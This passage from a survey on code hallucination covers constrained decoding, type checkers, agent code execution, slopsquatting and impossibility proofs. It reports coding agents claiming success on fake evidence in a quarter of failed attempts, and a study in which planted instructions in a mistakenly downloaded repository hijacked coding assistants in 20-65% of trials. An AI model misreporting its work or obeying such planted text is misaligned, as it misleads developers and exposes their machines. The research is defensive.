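Vercel ran the tests itself and has a commercial interest in showing that agents work well with its framework. The set has only 21 tasks. GPT 5.4's gain comes from two of them, and an agent that passes all 21 could still have a true failure rate of about 13%. The tests also measure completed tasks rather than invented names. Still, every agent listed improved, so the direction of the effect is plausible.

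These results are compatible with those from CloudAPIBench, where supplying a page every time hurt performance. The Next.js index covers the whole documentation and lets the agent choose what to read, while the CloudAPIBench search picked a single page, often the wrong one.

Web search helps less consistently. Fan and colleagues found that it halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, averaged over coding and other subjects. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of Misra and colleagues' version-specific problems by itself, but only 23.9% to 33.5% as an agent with web search, depending on the search tool. The agent also worked through the problems differently, so the search results may not have caused the whole drop. When the same agent could also run code, it solved 33.2% to 50.0%.

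#### An independent test of a documentation server

The scheduling experiment by Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues is more recent and comes from a university rather than a vendor. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each attempted six problems three times in each of three set-ups. To succeed, a program had to run without changes and find the best known schedule.

| Set-up | Correct programs, % | Average tokens per program |
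|---|---|---|
| One answer, no documentation | 14.8 | 12,000 |
| One agent with documentation | 33.3 | 440,000 |
| Two agents, one to plan and one to write code with documentation | 59.3 | 730,000 |

Documentation can't account for the whole improvement. The rise from 33.3% to 59.3% came from dividing the work between two agents, since both set-ups had the same documentation. The first rise came from adding both documentation and the chance to work in several steps. The agents used far more tokens because each call to the model resent the whole conversation, including every page retrieved so far. The researchers put the cost at roughly $0.30 to $1 per program.

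Across all three set-ups, the faulty programs contained 159 separate coding errors. Only 43 involved names that don't exist, while 78 misused real parts of the library, most often by importing something from the wrong module. Import errors were the first failure in 14 of the single agent's 54 programs, compared with three of the 54 written without documentation, so reading about a function evidently didn't ensure that the agent imported it correctly.

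Thirty of the 43 invented names were meant to read the solver's results. The documentation collection had no pages on that part of the library, so an agent that searched it for the right names would not have found them.

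## Can automatic checks catch invented names?

Automatic checks can catch most invented names when they have a complete list of the real ones. Software can block unlisted package names while a model writes an install command, and Python raises an error when it reaches a call to a missing function. But these checks don't show whether a real name suits the task, and blocking an invented function can lead a model to make a mistake that is harder to notice.

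### Blocking names during generation

The software that runs a language model normally picks the next token from the whole vocabulary. With constrained decoding, it first removes every token that would break a rule. For package names, the rule is that the finished name must be on a list.

Suppose the model has written the first part of a name. Let A be the set of tokens that would keep the text on the way to at least one listed name. A space or line break, which ends the name, belongs to A only if the name is already complete. If p(v) is the model's probability for a token v, its probability after masking is

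p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u) if v is in A, and 0 otherwise

The sum runs over all tokens u in A, so the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again.

For example, the Python package `tabula-py` extracts tables from PDF files, and PyPI also has an unrelated package called `tabula`. Suppose the list contains only these two names, a user wants to extract a table from a PDF, and the model has written `pip install tabula`. The probabilities in the table are made up.

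| Name so far | Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tabula` | End of the name | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| `tabula` | `-` | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| `tabula` | Anything else | 0.20 | 0 |
| `tabula-` | `py` | 0.25 | 1 |
| `tabula-` | Anything else | 0.75 | 0 |

Without the mask, the model writes `tabula` 40% of the time, `tabula-py` 10% of the time and an unlisted name the other 50%. With the mask, it writes each of the two real names half the time. It can no longer invent a package, but in half the cases it installs the wrong one. Because `tabula-py` is imported as `tabula`, the program will probably call `tabula.read_pdf`. If the `tabula` package is installed instead, the import works but the call raises an `AttributeError`.

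The right package became five times as likely, but only because many of the unlisted names also started with `tabula-`. The mask works one token at a time, so a real name can become more likely because it starts with the same characters as invented ones, even if it doesn't suit the task.

#### PackMonitor

In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this rule with a list of all 706,618 names on PyPI. Their system applies the mask only to names that follow `pip install` in a code block, so explanations and ordinary code are unchanged. They tested five open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 requests each. Without the mask, 3.3% to 8.4% of the recommended packages did not exist, and the mask reduced this to zero.

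The method guarantees this result, because the researchers checked the names against the same list they had used to constrain them. The experiment is more informative about speed. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, an increase of 0.06 to 0.58 seconds. Preparing the list for fast lookup takes 4.4 seconds, so the system does it once and stores the result.

The mask didn't change the models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. But those problems hardly ever need an install command, so the mask had little chance to affect the scores. Liu and colleagues also report that the models recommended about as many packages as before. This is true of four models, but CodeLlama's recommendations rose from 1,004 to 1,514 with the mask.

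They did not measure whether the packages suited the requests. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* proposes a way to do this. Each of its tasks comes from the description of a real package, and a recommendation counts as useful if it is that package or one of the nine with the most similar descriptions. Averaged over several decoding methods, only about 15% of the names that small models recommended met this standard. The measure is strict, since a general package such as NumPy can be useful for a task without having a similar description. Still, 15% is far below the share of names that exist, so a low rate of invented packages is weak evidence that the recommendations are useful.

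The guarantee also depends on the list being complete. If a company's private package is missing from it, the mask blocks the package's name and the model has to write another one. The same happens when a user asks for a package that doesn't exist. Once the model has started an install command, it can't stop to report the problem. PackMonitor also doesn't cover requirements files, which list the packages a project needs, and the researchers did not test it with coding agents.

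### Constraining functions as well as packages

The permitted function names depend on what comes before the dot. Only pandas names can follow `pd.`, and only string methods can follow a variable that holds text.

Such a mask would prevent `pd.read_yaml`, but the result could be worse. In the earlier made-up example, the model gave `yaml` a probability of 0.55 after `pd.read_` and gave `csv` 0.25. If the mask removed only `yaml`, the probability of `csv` would rise to about 0.56. The model would then probably write `pd.read_csv("staff.yaml")`, which can produce a meaningless table without raising an error. Ordinary constrained decoding doesn't delete `pd.read_` so that the model can use PyYAML instead.

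#### Type constraints

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general constraint for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. A type is a category of value, such as number or text, that determines which methods a value has. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. The constraint rejects a continuation that passes `num` as it is and accepts `.toString()`, which turns the number into text.

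Checking the whole vocabulary at every step would be too slow, so the software picks a token and then checks whether the code could still be completed into a well-typed program. If not, it sets the token's probability to zero and picks again. With the smallest model, the first choice passed 99.4% of the time.

The tests covered six open models and two sets of programming problems. In newly written programs, the constraint removed 75% of compilation errors on one set and 56% on the other. A mask that checked only grammar would have removed at most 9% and 5%. The share of correct programs rose by a relative 3.5% on average, and by 37% when the models were repairing broken programs. Generation took 39% to 52% longer.

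Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same software on the same models and found that the software made the models perform worse. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval programs that passed all tests, without and with the constraint. The second study's figures are for the lowest temperature it tested.

| Model | Mündler and colleagues | Biagiola and colleagues |
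|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 → 30.2 | 35.7 → 32.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 → 58.3 | 58.4 → 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 → 71.2 | 70.4 → 67.6 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 → 71.1 | 74.8 → 68.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 → 43.4 | 50.3 → 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 → 81.8 | 82.3 → 72.3 |

The results probably differ mainly because of which programs each team constrained. The software supports only part of TypeScript and rejects some valid code. To imitate a complete version, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraint and used the constraint only to rewrite those that didn't. A program that doesn't compile is already wrong, so the scores could only stay the same or rise. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraint to every program. When it rejected valid code, the model had to continue with something unlikely and sometimes kept writing until it ran out of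 time or tokens.

This can also happen when the constraint is right. In one case from Mündler and colleagues, CodeLlama tried to call `.sort` on a number, which has no such method. The constraint blocked the call, so the model wrote `.toString` and then added one text operation after another without finishing.

Biagiola and colleagues also tested a constraint that covered all of a language's grammar. It raised the share of correct programs by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Incomplete versions of the constraint lowered that share by up to 97%. Constraints therefore seem to help small models most, and to help only when the rules accept all valid code.

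Neither experiment tested invented library functions directly, because the TypeScript software doesn't support imports. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested them in Python, with rules they generated automatically from library documentation. They ran three small models on three sets of tasks. With the rules, the share of programs with hallucinations fell in six of the nine combinations and rose in three, while the share of correct programs fell in six. Each answer took about 12 seconds longer than without the rules. The rules covered only calls that began with a library's name or usual abbreviation, so the models could still invent methods of other objects.

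In one of these tasks, a model had to draw a horizontal chart. Without the constraint, it passed the plotting function a parameter the function doesn't accept. With the constraint, it used only valid parameters, but the chart still wasn't horizontal.

Developers who use a commercial model over the internet usually can't add such constraints, because doing so requires access to the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The company that runs the model can add them, and some companies already use this technique to guarantee valid JSON.

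### Checking finished code without running it

Static analysis examines code without running it. The simplest check for invented packages collects the names after `import`, removes modules that come with the language and looks up the rest in a registry. Both the removal and the lookup can go wrong. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reports that, in its tests, treating built-in Python modules such as `math` as missing packages inflated the measured rate of invention by up to 9.4 percentage points. A developer using a check with this fault would get the same false alarms.

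Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) ran a registry check on 1,734 Python programs from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*. After matching import names to package names, they found that the newer models almost never imported an invented package on realistic tasks. This rate is well below the roughly 4% that Churilov measured, perhaps because the tasks mostly need popular libraries. A registry check can't detect an invented name that someone has since registered.

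#### What type checkers catch

Catching invented functions requires a type checker, a program that works out what kind of value each variable holds and whether the code uses it correctly. The invented function `pd.read_yaml` is easy to catch because the checker identifies `pd` as pandas and can look up the name in a file that lists the library's functions.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two Python type checkers, Mypy and Pyright, and their own documentation-based rules on programs written by six models, including Claude 3 and GPT-4. The tools flagged 14% to 85% of the programs with library hallucinations, depending on the model and the tasks. The researchers then examined 200 hallucinations from each set of tasks by hand, recording whether a type checker had flagged the program for the right reason and whether a better tool of this kind could have.

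| Set of tasks | Flagged, % | Flagged for the right reason, % | Could be caught at best, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 77.0 |
| ODEX | 19.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0 | 10.0 | 48.5 |

The 85% is higher than any of the best-case figures because it includes programs that a tool flagged for the wrong reason. False alarms were also common. Only about a third of the Claude 3 programs that Pyright flagged on BigCodeBench contained an error.

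The best-case figures may be too pessimistic for invented names, because Miranda-Pena and colleagues selected their sample by error type, and it includes other failures. On ODEX and BigCodeBench, more than a third came from vague requests. For example, a request might mention a "dataset" without saying whether the program would receive a pandas table or a NumPy array, and no check of the code could reveal which one the test would use.

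#### Why Python is hard to check

In Java or TypeScript, the type of each variable is usually fixed before the program runs. In Python, it can depend on the data. Suppose `staff` is a pandas table and a program contains this line:

```python
result = staff[columns].to_frame()
```

If `columns` is the text `"age"`, then `staff[columns]` is a single column, which has a `to_frame` method. If `columns` is the list `["age", "pay"]`, the result is a smaller table, which doesn't have that method, so calling it raises an `AttributeError`. When `columns` comes from a settings file, a type checker can't determine which case applies. Pandas also lets programmers write `staff.salary` for the column called `salary`, so whether that attribute exists depends on the file the user loads.

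A checker can respond to this uncertainty by flagging the line, which produces false alarms, or by accepting it, which lets some invented names through. Developers can reduce the problem by declaring types in their code, but library descriptions also have gaps. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that some did not state what shape of data a function accepts.

The six models in that study are old, and newer ones invent fewer functions. But the limits on what a checker can work out come from Python, so they would still apply to newer models' code.

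#### Hallucination Inspector

Java is easier to check. In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) describe a checker for Java programs that run on Android, Google's system for phones. They collected a list of every public class, method and constant from the official Android specification. The checker looks up each of a program's names in this list and follows chains of calls from left to right. For `f.g().h()`, it finds the type of `f`, checks that this type has a method `g`, then checks that the type `g` returns has a method `h`.

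A check has to work out what kind of object each method is called on, because many invented calls combine real names. In one example, a model had to replace an outdated way of setting up sound in an app. It called `setStreamType` on a new kind of object that doesn't have that method. The method belonged to the older interface, so a simple search of the documentation would have found the name and missed the error.

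The researchers asked two open models to update the same 51 pieces of outdated code. Qwen2.5 32B invented something in 26 of them and Codestral 22B in 21. The tool found 73% of the inventions in Qwen2.5's code and 90% of those in Codestral's, with no false alarms. GPT-5-mini, which judged the same code without the specification, found 67% of the inventions in Qwen2.5's code and 56% of those in Codestral's. A third of its warnings about Qwen2.5's code and half of those about Codestral's were wrong.

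The two models produced only 55 pieces of code without an invention, so a false alarm rate of up to about 5% could have gone unnoticed. The tool missed some calls with the wrong types of arguments, including calls to real method names where no version of the method accepted those arguments.

#### Finding an error and fixing it

Miranda-Pena and colleagues also gave the type checkers' reports to OpenAI's o3-mini and asked it to repair the programs. More of the programs then ran, with the share rising from 73% to 80% for Claude 3 on DS-1000. But o3-mini did slightly better without the reports, at 82%. Hallucinations often made up as large a share of the remaining errors as before, though their number may still have fallen because there were fewer errors in total. A report that `read_yaml` doesn't exist doesn't include what the model should use instead.

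### Running the code

A coding agent can run its program, read the error and look up an alternative. With the staff list, the process might go like this:

1. The agent writes a program that calls `pd.read_yaml("staff.yaml")` and runs it.
2. Python stops with `AttributeError: module 'pandas' has no attribute 'read_yaml'`. The agent's software adds this message to the model's input.
3. The agent runs a short command that prints every name in the installed pandas library that begins with `read_`. The list has no YAML reader.
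4. The agent checks that PyYAML is installed, replaces the call with `yaml.safe_load` and builds the table from the result.
5. The agent runs the program again and compares the first few rows with the file.

The lookup in step 3 keeps the model from guessing again. The error message rules out one name, but a model relying on memory could try another plausible one. The comparison in step 5 matters too, because a switch to `pd.read_csv` would also have made the error disappear.

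Agents can spend a lot of time on such corrections. *StateMirror* (2026) analyses 4,398 records of coding agents at work and describes wasteful loops after invalid tool calls (tool calls are the commands through which an agent acts). It presents a program that checks each call against the current state of the agent's environment before the call runs. With this feedback, agents corrected 95% of the invalid calls, and tasks took 15.8% less time. These were calls to the agent's own tools rather than to libraries, but checking library names before each run might save time in the same way.

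Running code doesn't always lead to a correction. In the bug-fixing experiments in *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), commercial agents changed their code after running it in 49.2% of cases. The figure was 67.5% for Anthropic's Claude Code and 31.0% for OpenAI's Codex. Often no change was needed, because most repairs took a single edit. But passing its own tests did not reliably mean that an agent had fixed the bug, because those tests sometimes differed from the official ones.

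#### How many invented names remain in finished work?

There is very little evidence on how often invented interfaces remain in the code that agents deliver. The 2026 studies of agents mostly count invalid tool calls, failed tests and unsuccessful repairs, and don't report invented library names separately.

The closest figures are slightly older. For *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini agent to build the same 100 projects each. They then tried to run each project on a clean computer, installing only the packages the agent had listed. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran without changes. The success rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java.

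Of the 95 failures, 50 came from bugs in the code and ten from packages that the agent had used but not listed. The missing packages were real, such as `bcrypt`. Vangala and colleagues did not count invented functions, which could be among the bugs. But only 13 of the 120 Python projects failed, so at most 11% failed because of an invented name, and the true share is probably much lower. These tests couldn't detect invented names in parts of a project that did not run.

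### Are invented functions the least harmful errors?

In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) argues that developers worry too much about invented functions. An invented method causes an error when the program runs, so it is easier to notice than a false statement in an essay, which a reader has to check carefully. The developer can fix the error or give the message to the model, and many agents do this automatically. He thinks code that runs but does the wrong thing is the real danger, and that developers should always try a program themselves before trusting it.

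He is right about the typical case. A call to `pd.read_yaml` in the main part of a program wastes perhaps a minute of a developer's time, while a wrong column separator can spoil a report without anyone noticing. But his argument depends on the program reaching the invented name and showing the error. The table gives three cases in which that doesn't happen.

| Code | When the program runs | Can a type checker flag it? |
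|---|---|---|
| `pd.read_yaml` in the main part | It stops with an error | Yes |
| `pd.read_yaml` in a section for missing files | No error until a file is missing | Yes |
| `pd.read_yaml` inside code that catches all errors | It continues without the data | Yes |
| `pd.read_csv("staff.yaml")`, described as reading YAML | It produces a meaningless table | No |

#### Code that never runs

Willison acknowledges the second case. He writes that he has often regretted assuming that rarely used code worked. Such code often handles emergencies, for example by loading a backup when the main file is damaged. If that code calls an invented function, the developer may find out only when the backup is needed.

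Automated tests can catch an invented name only if they run the line that contains it. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of models that repair programs, describes repairs that contain hallucinations but pass all the developers' tests, because no test uses the invented behaviour.

Tests can also hide an invented name by replacing the real library with a mock, a stand-in that returns preset values. Python's standard `Mock` object accepts any method name by default, so a test that uses one in place of pandas will let the invented `pd.read_yaml` pass. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' changes to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other developers' changes. Python's `autospec` option can prevent the problem by limiting a mock to the names in the real library.

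#### Errors that the program catches

Programs often catch errors so that one bad file doesn't stop everything:

```python
try:
    df = pd.read_yaml("staff.yaml")
except Exception:
    df = pd.DataFrame()
```

The second part is meant for damaged or missing files, but it also catches the `AttributeError`, so the program always continues with an empty table, even when the file is fine. Catching only the expected errors, such as `FileNotFoundError`, would leave the `AttributeError` uncaught.

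An agent can also hide a failure when it reports on its work. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that in 26% of failed attempts, command-line coding agents claimed success or results based on fake evidence. That figure covers all kinds of failure, and invented functions may account for few of them. Still, it gives developers a reason to run the program themselves, as Willison recommends, instead of relying on an agent's statement that it works.

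#### Real functions with false descriptions

The error in the last row of the table is the hardest to catch automatically, because `read_csv` and its argument are both valid. A test could catch it by loading a small YAML file with two known employees and checking that the output contains exactly those two rows. The developer has to work out the expected output independently, because a model that treats `read_csv` as a YAML reader might also write a test that accepts meaningless output.

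Because the program runs, Willison would probably count this among the more dangerous mistakes, so it doesn't contradict his ranking. Invented packages are a more serious exception, because installing one that a stranger has registered can do damage before the program runs.

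## What if someone registers an invented package name?

If someone registers an invented package name, the install command that used to fail will install that person's code. PyPI and npm let anyone publish under most unused names, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. People register a small share of the names that models invent, and at least one such package contained malware. There is little evidence so far that attackers choose names because language models suggest them.

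### Slopsquatting

Attackers have long published malware under names that resemble popular packages and waited for developers to make a typing error. In slopsquatting, they instead register package names that language models invent. "Slop" is a disparaging word for AI output. Hillah and colleagues credit the term "slopsquatting" to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation and date its spread to April 2025.

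While a name is unclaimed, `pip install` fails, and a coding agent can try something else. After an attacker registers the name, the same command succeeds, so the agent gets no warning. The package's code can run during installation or when a program first imports it, often with access to the developer's files and passwords. Because models tend to invent the same names repeatedly, and different models sometimes invent the same ones, one registration could reach many people.

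Willison (2024), in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes an early demonstration by the researcher Bar Lanyado. Models repeatedly recommended installing `huggingface-cli`, which didn't exist, so Lanyado published a harmless package under that name. It had 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of these were probably automated, and people could also have guessed the name without a model's help. In The Register's *LLMs can’t stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything* (2025), Larson says that without more transparency, it is probably impossible to count the installations caused by hallucinations.

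### How often do people register invented names?

Churilov had a list of the package names that all five of his models had invented, and he intended to keep it private. He sent it to PyPI and the security firm Socket on April 29, 2026, but accidentally put it online the next day, and it stayed there until November. He used the accident as a natural experiment. If publishing invented names attracts attackers, people should register the published names more often than the unpublished ones.

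| Invented names | Number | Registered within about six months |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 104 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Not published | 2,178 | 24 (1.1%) |
| Total | 2,282 | 25 (1.1%) |

The main test compared the published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, grouped by length and how often they occurred. None of the 87 published names in this comparison had been registered, while two of the 101 unpublished ones had. The 95% interval for the difference was −6.9 to +2.5 percentage points.

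That interval seems to rule out a large effect, but it is based on only two registrations. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the share of registered names from 1% to about 10.5%. The list also received little attention. The archived copy was downloaded 20 times, and only one other public copy is known. A widely shared list might well have a different effect.

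The 1% figure also includes names that nobody outside the registries can claim. PyPI prohibits some names and rejects others that are too similar to existing ones. It told Churilov that only 41 of the 121 Python names on his original list were still open to registration. The share registered must therefore be higher among names that people can register.

#### Malware under invented names

Of the 25 registered packages, one contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22, so more of them could contain malware. Some people who registered packages may have been researchers, or developers who wanted to keep attackers from using the names.

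The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the experiment began. Churilov considers such names natural targets for attackers. The 13 on npm are less of a concern because npm has replaced those packages with its own placeholders. The other ten are Python names whose packages PyPI has removed.

These records come from a public database called OSV, where "malware" is a broad label. OpenSourceMalware reports that 25% to 41% of the packages added to OSV as malicious between October 2024 and January 2025 came from researchers seeking rewards for finding security flaws.

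### Have attackers used slopsquatting?

The best-known suspected case is a set of npm packages called PhantomRaven. Koi Security (2025) found 126 of them, with more than 86,000 downloads, and said their names exploited AI hallucinations. But it reported no test in which a model suggested any of these names. Many were shortened forms of real package names, which a person might also type.

Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, identified 88 more packages. The person who published the packages then contacted the researchers, denied malicious intent, and said they were meant to show companies that they were vulnerable. Misal and Raj found that the code collected far more information than such a demonstration needs, though it apparently did not send out passwords or other secrets.

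A larger campaign in August 2026 was clearly malicious, but its connection to language models is also uncertain. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher who thought the package names might be invented by AI or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes names that combine a few recurring terms with other words, which suggests automatic generation, but it presents no evidence that models recommend them.

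### An invented package in 237 repositories

An invented package name can spread without an attacker, as `react-codeshift` did. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found instructions to run this npm package in 237 repositories (project folders) on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Nobody had published the package. Its name seems to combine those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

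In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026) traced the name to a single October 2025 update that added 47 AI-written "skills", or instruction files for agents. Other developers copied the files, and one translated them into Japanese. The instructions used `npx`, a command that downloads a package and runs it in one step.

Eriksen registered the name in January 2026 with a harmless package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to automated copying and security scans, and then one to four a day over the five days he shows. Unused packages normally drop to zero downloads, so he believes the later ones came from agents following the instructions. That inference is reasonable, but he couldn't see who downloaded the package. Nobody was harmed, and none of the repositories was a major project.

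### What the "HalluSquatting" study demonstrated

In July 2026, press reports such as *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) described a way to hijack computers through AI hallucinations. The study they covered, *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), was about GitHub repositories and agent skills, not packages in a registry.

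A repository's address includes its owner's name, which users often leave out when they ask an agent to download a project. Researchers gave six models only a project's name and asked for the download command. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers for ten popular projects from 2025, but in only 0.9% for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that most of the newer projects appeared after the models' training ended.

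Web search prevented most of these errors. In tests with the coding agent Cursor CLI, 93.4% of the addresses were right when the agent searched first, compared with 0.9% when it didn't. But searching didn't always show which project the user meant when several had the same name.

The researchers also registered one of the wrong addresses and placed instructions for agents there. The attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials across six coding assistants, depending on the assistant and the type of attack. This shows that an agent can download a stranger's project by mistake and then obey text inside it. The researchers tested the attack only on their own machines and did not build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

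### Packages that exist but are the wrong ones

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested two open Llama models. They wrote 300 requests for Python code, about a third designed to provoke invented names. Their system looked up each package name on PyPI, and if the name existed, a classifier judged whether it looked suspicious. The system flagged names 179 times. In 90 of these cases, the package already existed, and Raj and Sahu describe such packages as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

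That share is probably too high, because the system takes names from import lines as well as install commands. The name `pil` accounts for 36 of the 90 cases, but `from PIL import Image` correctly imports the real image library Pillow. In all, at least 54 of the 90 cases involve names that are correct in an import line. Raj and Sahu also say they did not check every package and some may be legitimate niche projects.

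The lookalikes are still a risk, because a developer or agent that sees `import tabula` fail may respond with `pip install tabula`. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four of the names in September:

| Name on PyPI | Last release | Package the developer probably wants |
|---|---|---|
| `pil` | Years ago | `pillow` |
| `faiss` | April 2019 | `faiss-cpu` |
| `tabula` | November 2012 | `tabula-py` |
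| `haystack` | July 2017 | `haystack-ai` |

The `haystack` package searches a running program's memory, while `haystack-ai` is a framework for building AI applications. Schipper doesn't report malware in any of the four, but they would all pass a check that only tests whether a package exists.

Such a check can also reject a good package. Schipper collected the 34 package names that his agents had tried to install in August. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was a private package he had written.

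### Why a registry lookup is not enough

Only the pandas developers can add `read_yaml` to the official library, so the installed library is a reliable record of its own functions. But strangers can add names to a package registry, so an entry there shows that a package exists, not that it is safe or that it is the one the model described. Constrained decoding has the same weakness, since it lets the model name a malicious package if that package is on the allowed list.

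An attacker could also corrupt a model's training. Adaptive unlearning treats the names in a saved copy of a registry as real, so it would reinforce any invented name that an attacker had registered before the copy was saved. Churilov calls this "oracle poisoning" because the registry acts as an oracle that labels names as real or invented.

In Churilov's data, people registered 22 of 1,746 invented Python names within about six months. A list of packages saved at the end of that period would have mislabelled about 1.3% of the invented names as real. But an attacker trying to corrupt the labels could register many names at once. An older list would leave less time for this, but training would then suppress real packages published after the list was saved.

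### Which defences help?

The table compares three automatic rules on four kinds of package. The age limit rejects packages first published less than a year ago.

| Package | Must exist in the registry | Must be on an approved list | Must be at least a year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name that an attacker has just registered | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Old lookalike, such as `tabula` | Allowed | Blocked, unless someone approved it by mistake | Allowed |
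| New and legitimate package | Allowed | Blocked until someone approves it | Blocked |
| Popular package that an attacker has taken over | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

#### Approved packages

A list of approved packages is the strongest of these rules against slopsquatting, because it blocks an invented name whether or not anyone has registered it. But developers have to wait while someone assesses each new package.

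An approved package can later become unsafe. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes an August attack on the maintainer of `keyv`, a data-storage library with over 600 million downloads a month. The attackers used stolen credentials to add malicious code to `keyv` and the maintainer's other packages. A list that approved these packages by name would have allowed the malicious releases.

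Approving specific versions is safer. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a statement by Larson that Willison quotes. This stops an attacker who takes over a project from adding a malicious file to an old, trusted release.

#### Age and reputation

A minimum age of one year would have blocked all 25 of the newly registered names in Churilov's experiment. It would also block every legitimate package first published in the past year, and attackers can wait. *CHASE* (2026) cites a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud services and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. PyPI also sometimes lets a new owner take over an abandoned package, so an old name can have an unknown new publisher.

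Reputation is hard to measure automatically. In Raj and Sahu's classifier, the number of listed maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link accounted for 82% of the signal. They warn that an attacker may be able to fake such details, and that new legitimate packages tend to look suspicious. Download counts can also mislead, as the automated downloads of `react-codeshift` show.

#### Blocking names in the registry

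Registries can protect everyone by prohibiting anyone from registering an invented name. In the forum thread *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a developer describes registering likely names before attackers can, and another replies that it would be simpler to ask PyPI to prohibit them. Either approach works only for names somebody has thought of, and models can invent others.

#### Human review

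People can catch a wrong package if they know what to look for, but a plausible name is easy to approve. Developers copied the instructions for `react-codeshift` into hundreds of repositories without noticing that the package didn't exist. `npx` asks for confirmation before it downloads a new package, but Eriksen thinks most people and agents simply agree.

A better review would compare the install command with the official documentation and check who published the package. This needn't take long if the reviewer looks only at packages new to the project. Schipper's agents tried to install 34 different packages in a month, few enough for one person to check.

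## Do impossibility proofs rule out a solution?

The impossibility proofs do not rule out a system that never invents a package or function. They show that no single model can answer every possible question correctly, and that a model will usually be wrong if it guesses beyond what it has seen and can't tell good guesses from bad ones. A system can avoid inventing names by looking them up in a complete list and declining to answer if it finds nothing, though this leaves some requests unanswered.

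### The diagonal argument

The best-known proof, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), uses a method that Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The paper treats a language model as a computable function, which here means a program that accepts any text, always stops and returns a text. Another function, f, gives the one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if its output differs from f's for at least one input.

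Suppose we list models in rows and yes-or-no questions in columns:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

We fill in the last row by reversing the bold answer in each column. Model 0 is then wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on, however long the list is. Xu and colleagues give each stage of a model's training its own row, so further training doesn't help. If answers can be any text, we can also make the correct answer to question n differ from the answers of models 0 through n. Every model is then wrong about infinitely many questions.

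A program could fill in the last row by running the models, so f is computable too. This proves the main theorem, that for every computable model there is a computable f that the model gets wrong infinitely often.

The proof starts with the model and then constructs a truth that contradicts it. If we start with a computable truth f instead, some model never errs, namely the program that computes f. The functions in pandas 3.1.0 form a finite list, which a program can store, and the pandas developers did not choose them to contradict a model's answers.

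*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from the same kind of argument that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible", even if a second language model corrects the first. That is true if "hallucination-free" means being right for every possible f, but it doesn't follow that a model must be wrong about a particular library.

Xu and colleagues are more careful about what the theorem covers. They say it doesn't apply to models with access to external knowledge, such as a database, because these get information about f that is not in their training examples. They also say a model that never answers never hallucinates. Strictly, however, their definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f gives a different answer, so the theorem is about failing to give the right answer rather than making something up.

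Some of their examples show real limits on what a model can compute. There are 2ⁿ strings of n letters in a two-letter alphabet, which is over a million for n = 20, so a model that has to list them all soon runs out of time as n grows. Looking up a package name doesn't require that kind of exhaustive listing.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept and strengthen the diagonal argument. They construct a single set of correct answers that every computable model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. (No program can compute those answers, because that program would itself be a model that gets them all right.) But they argue that this doesn't matter in practice, because infinitely many possible errors can have a tiny total probability.

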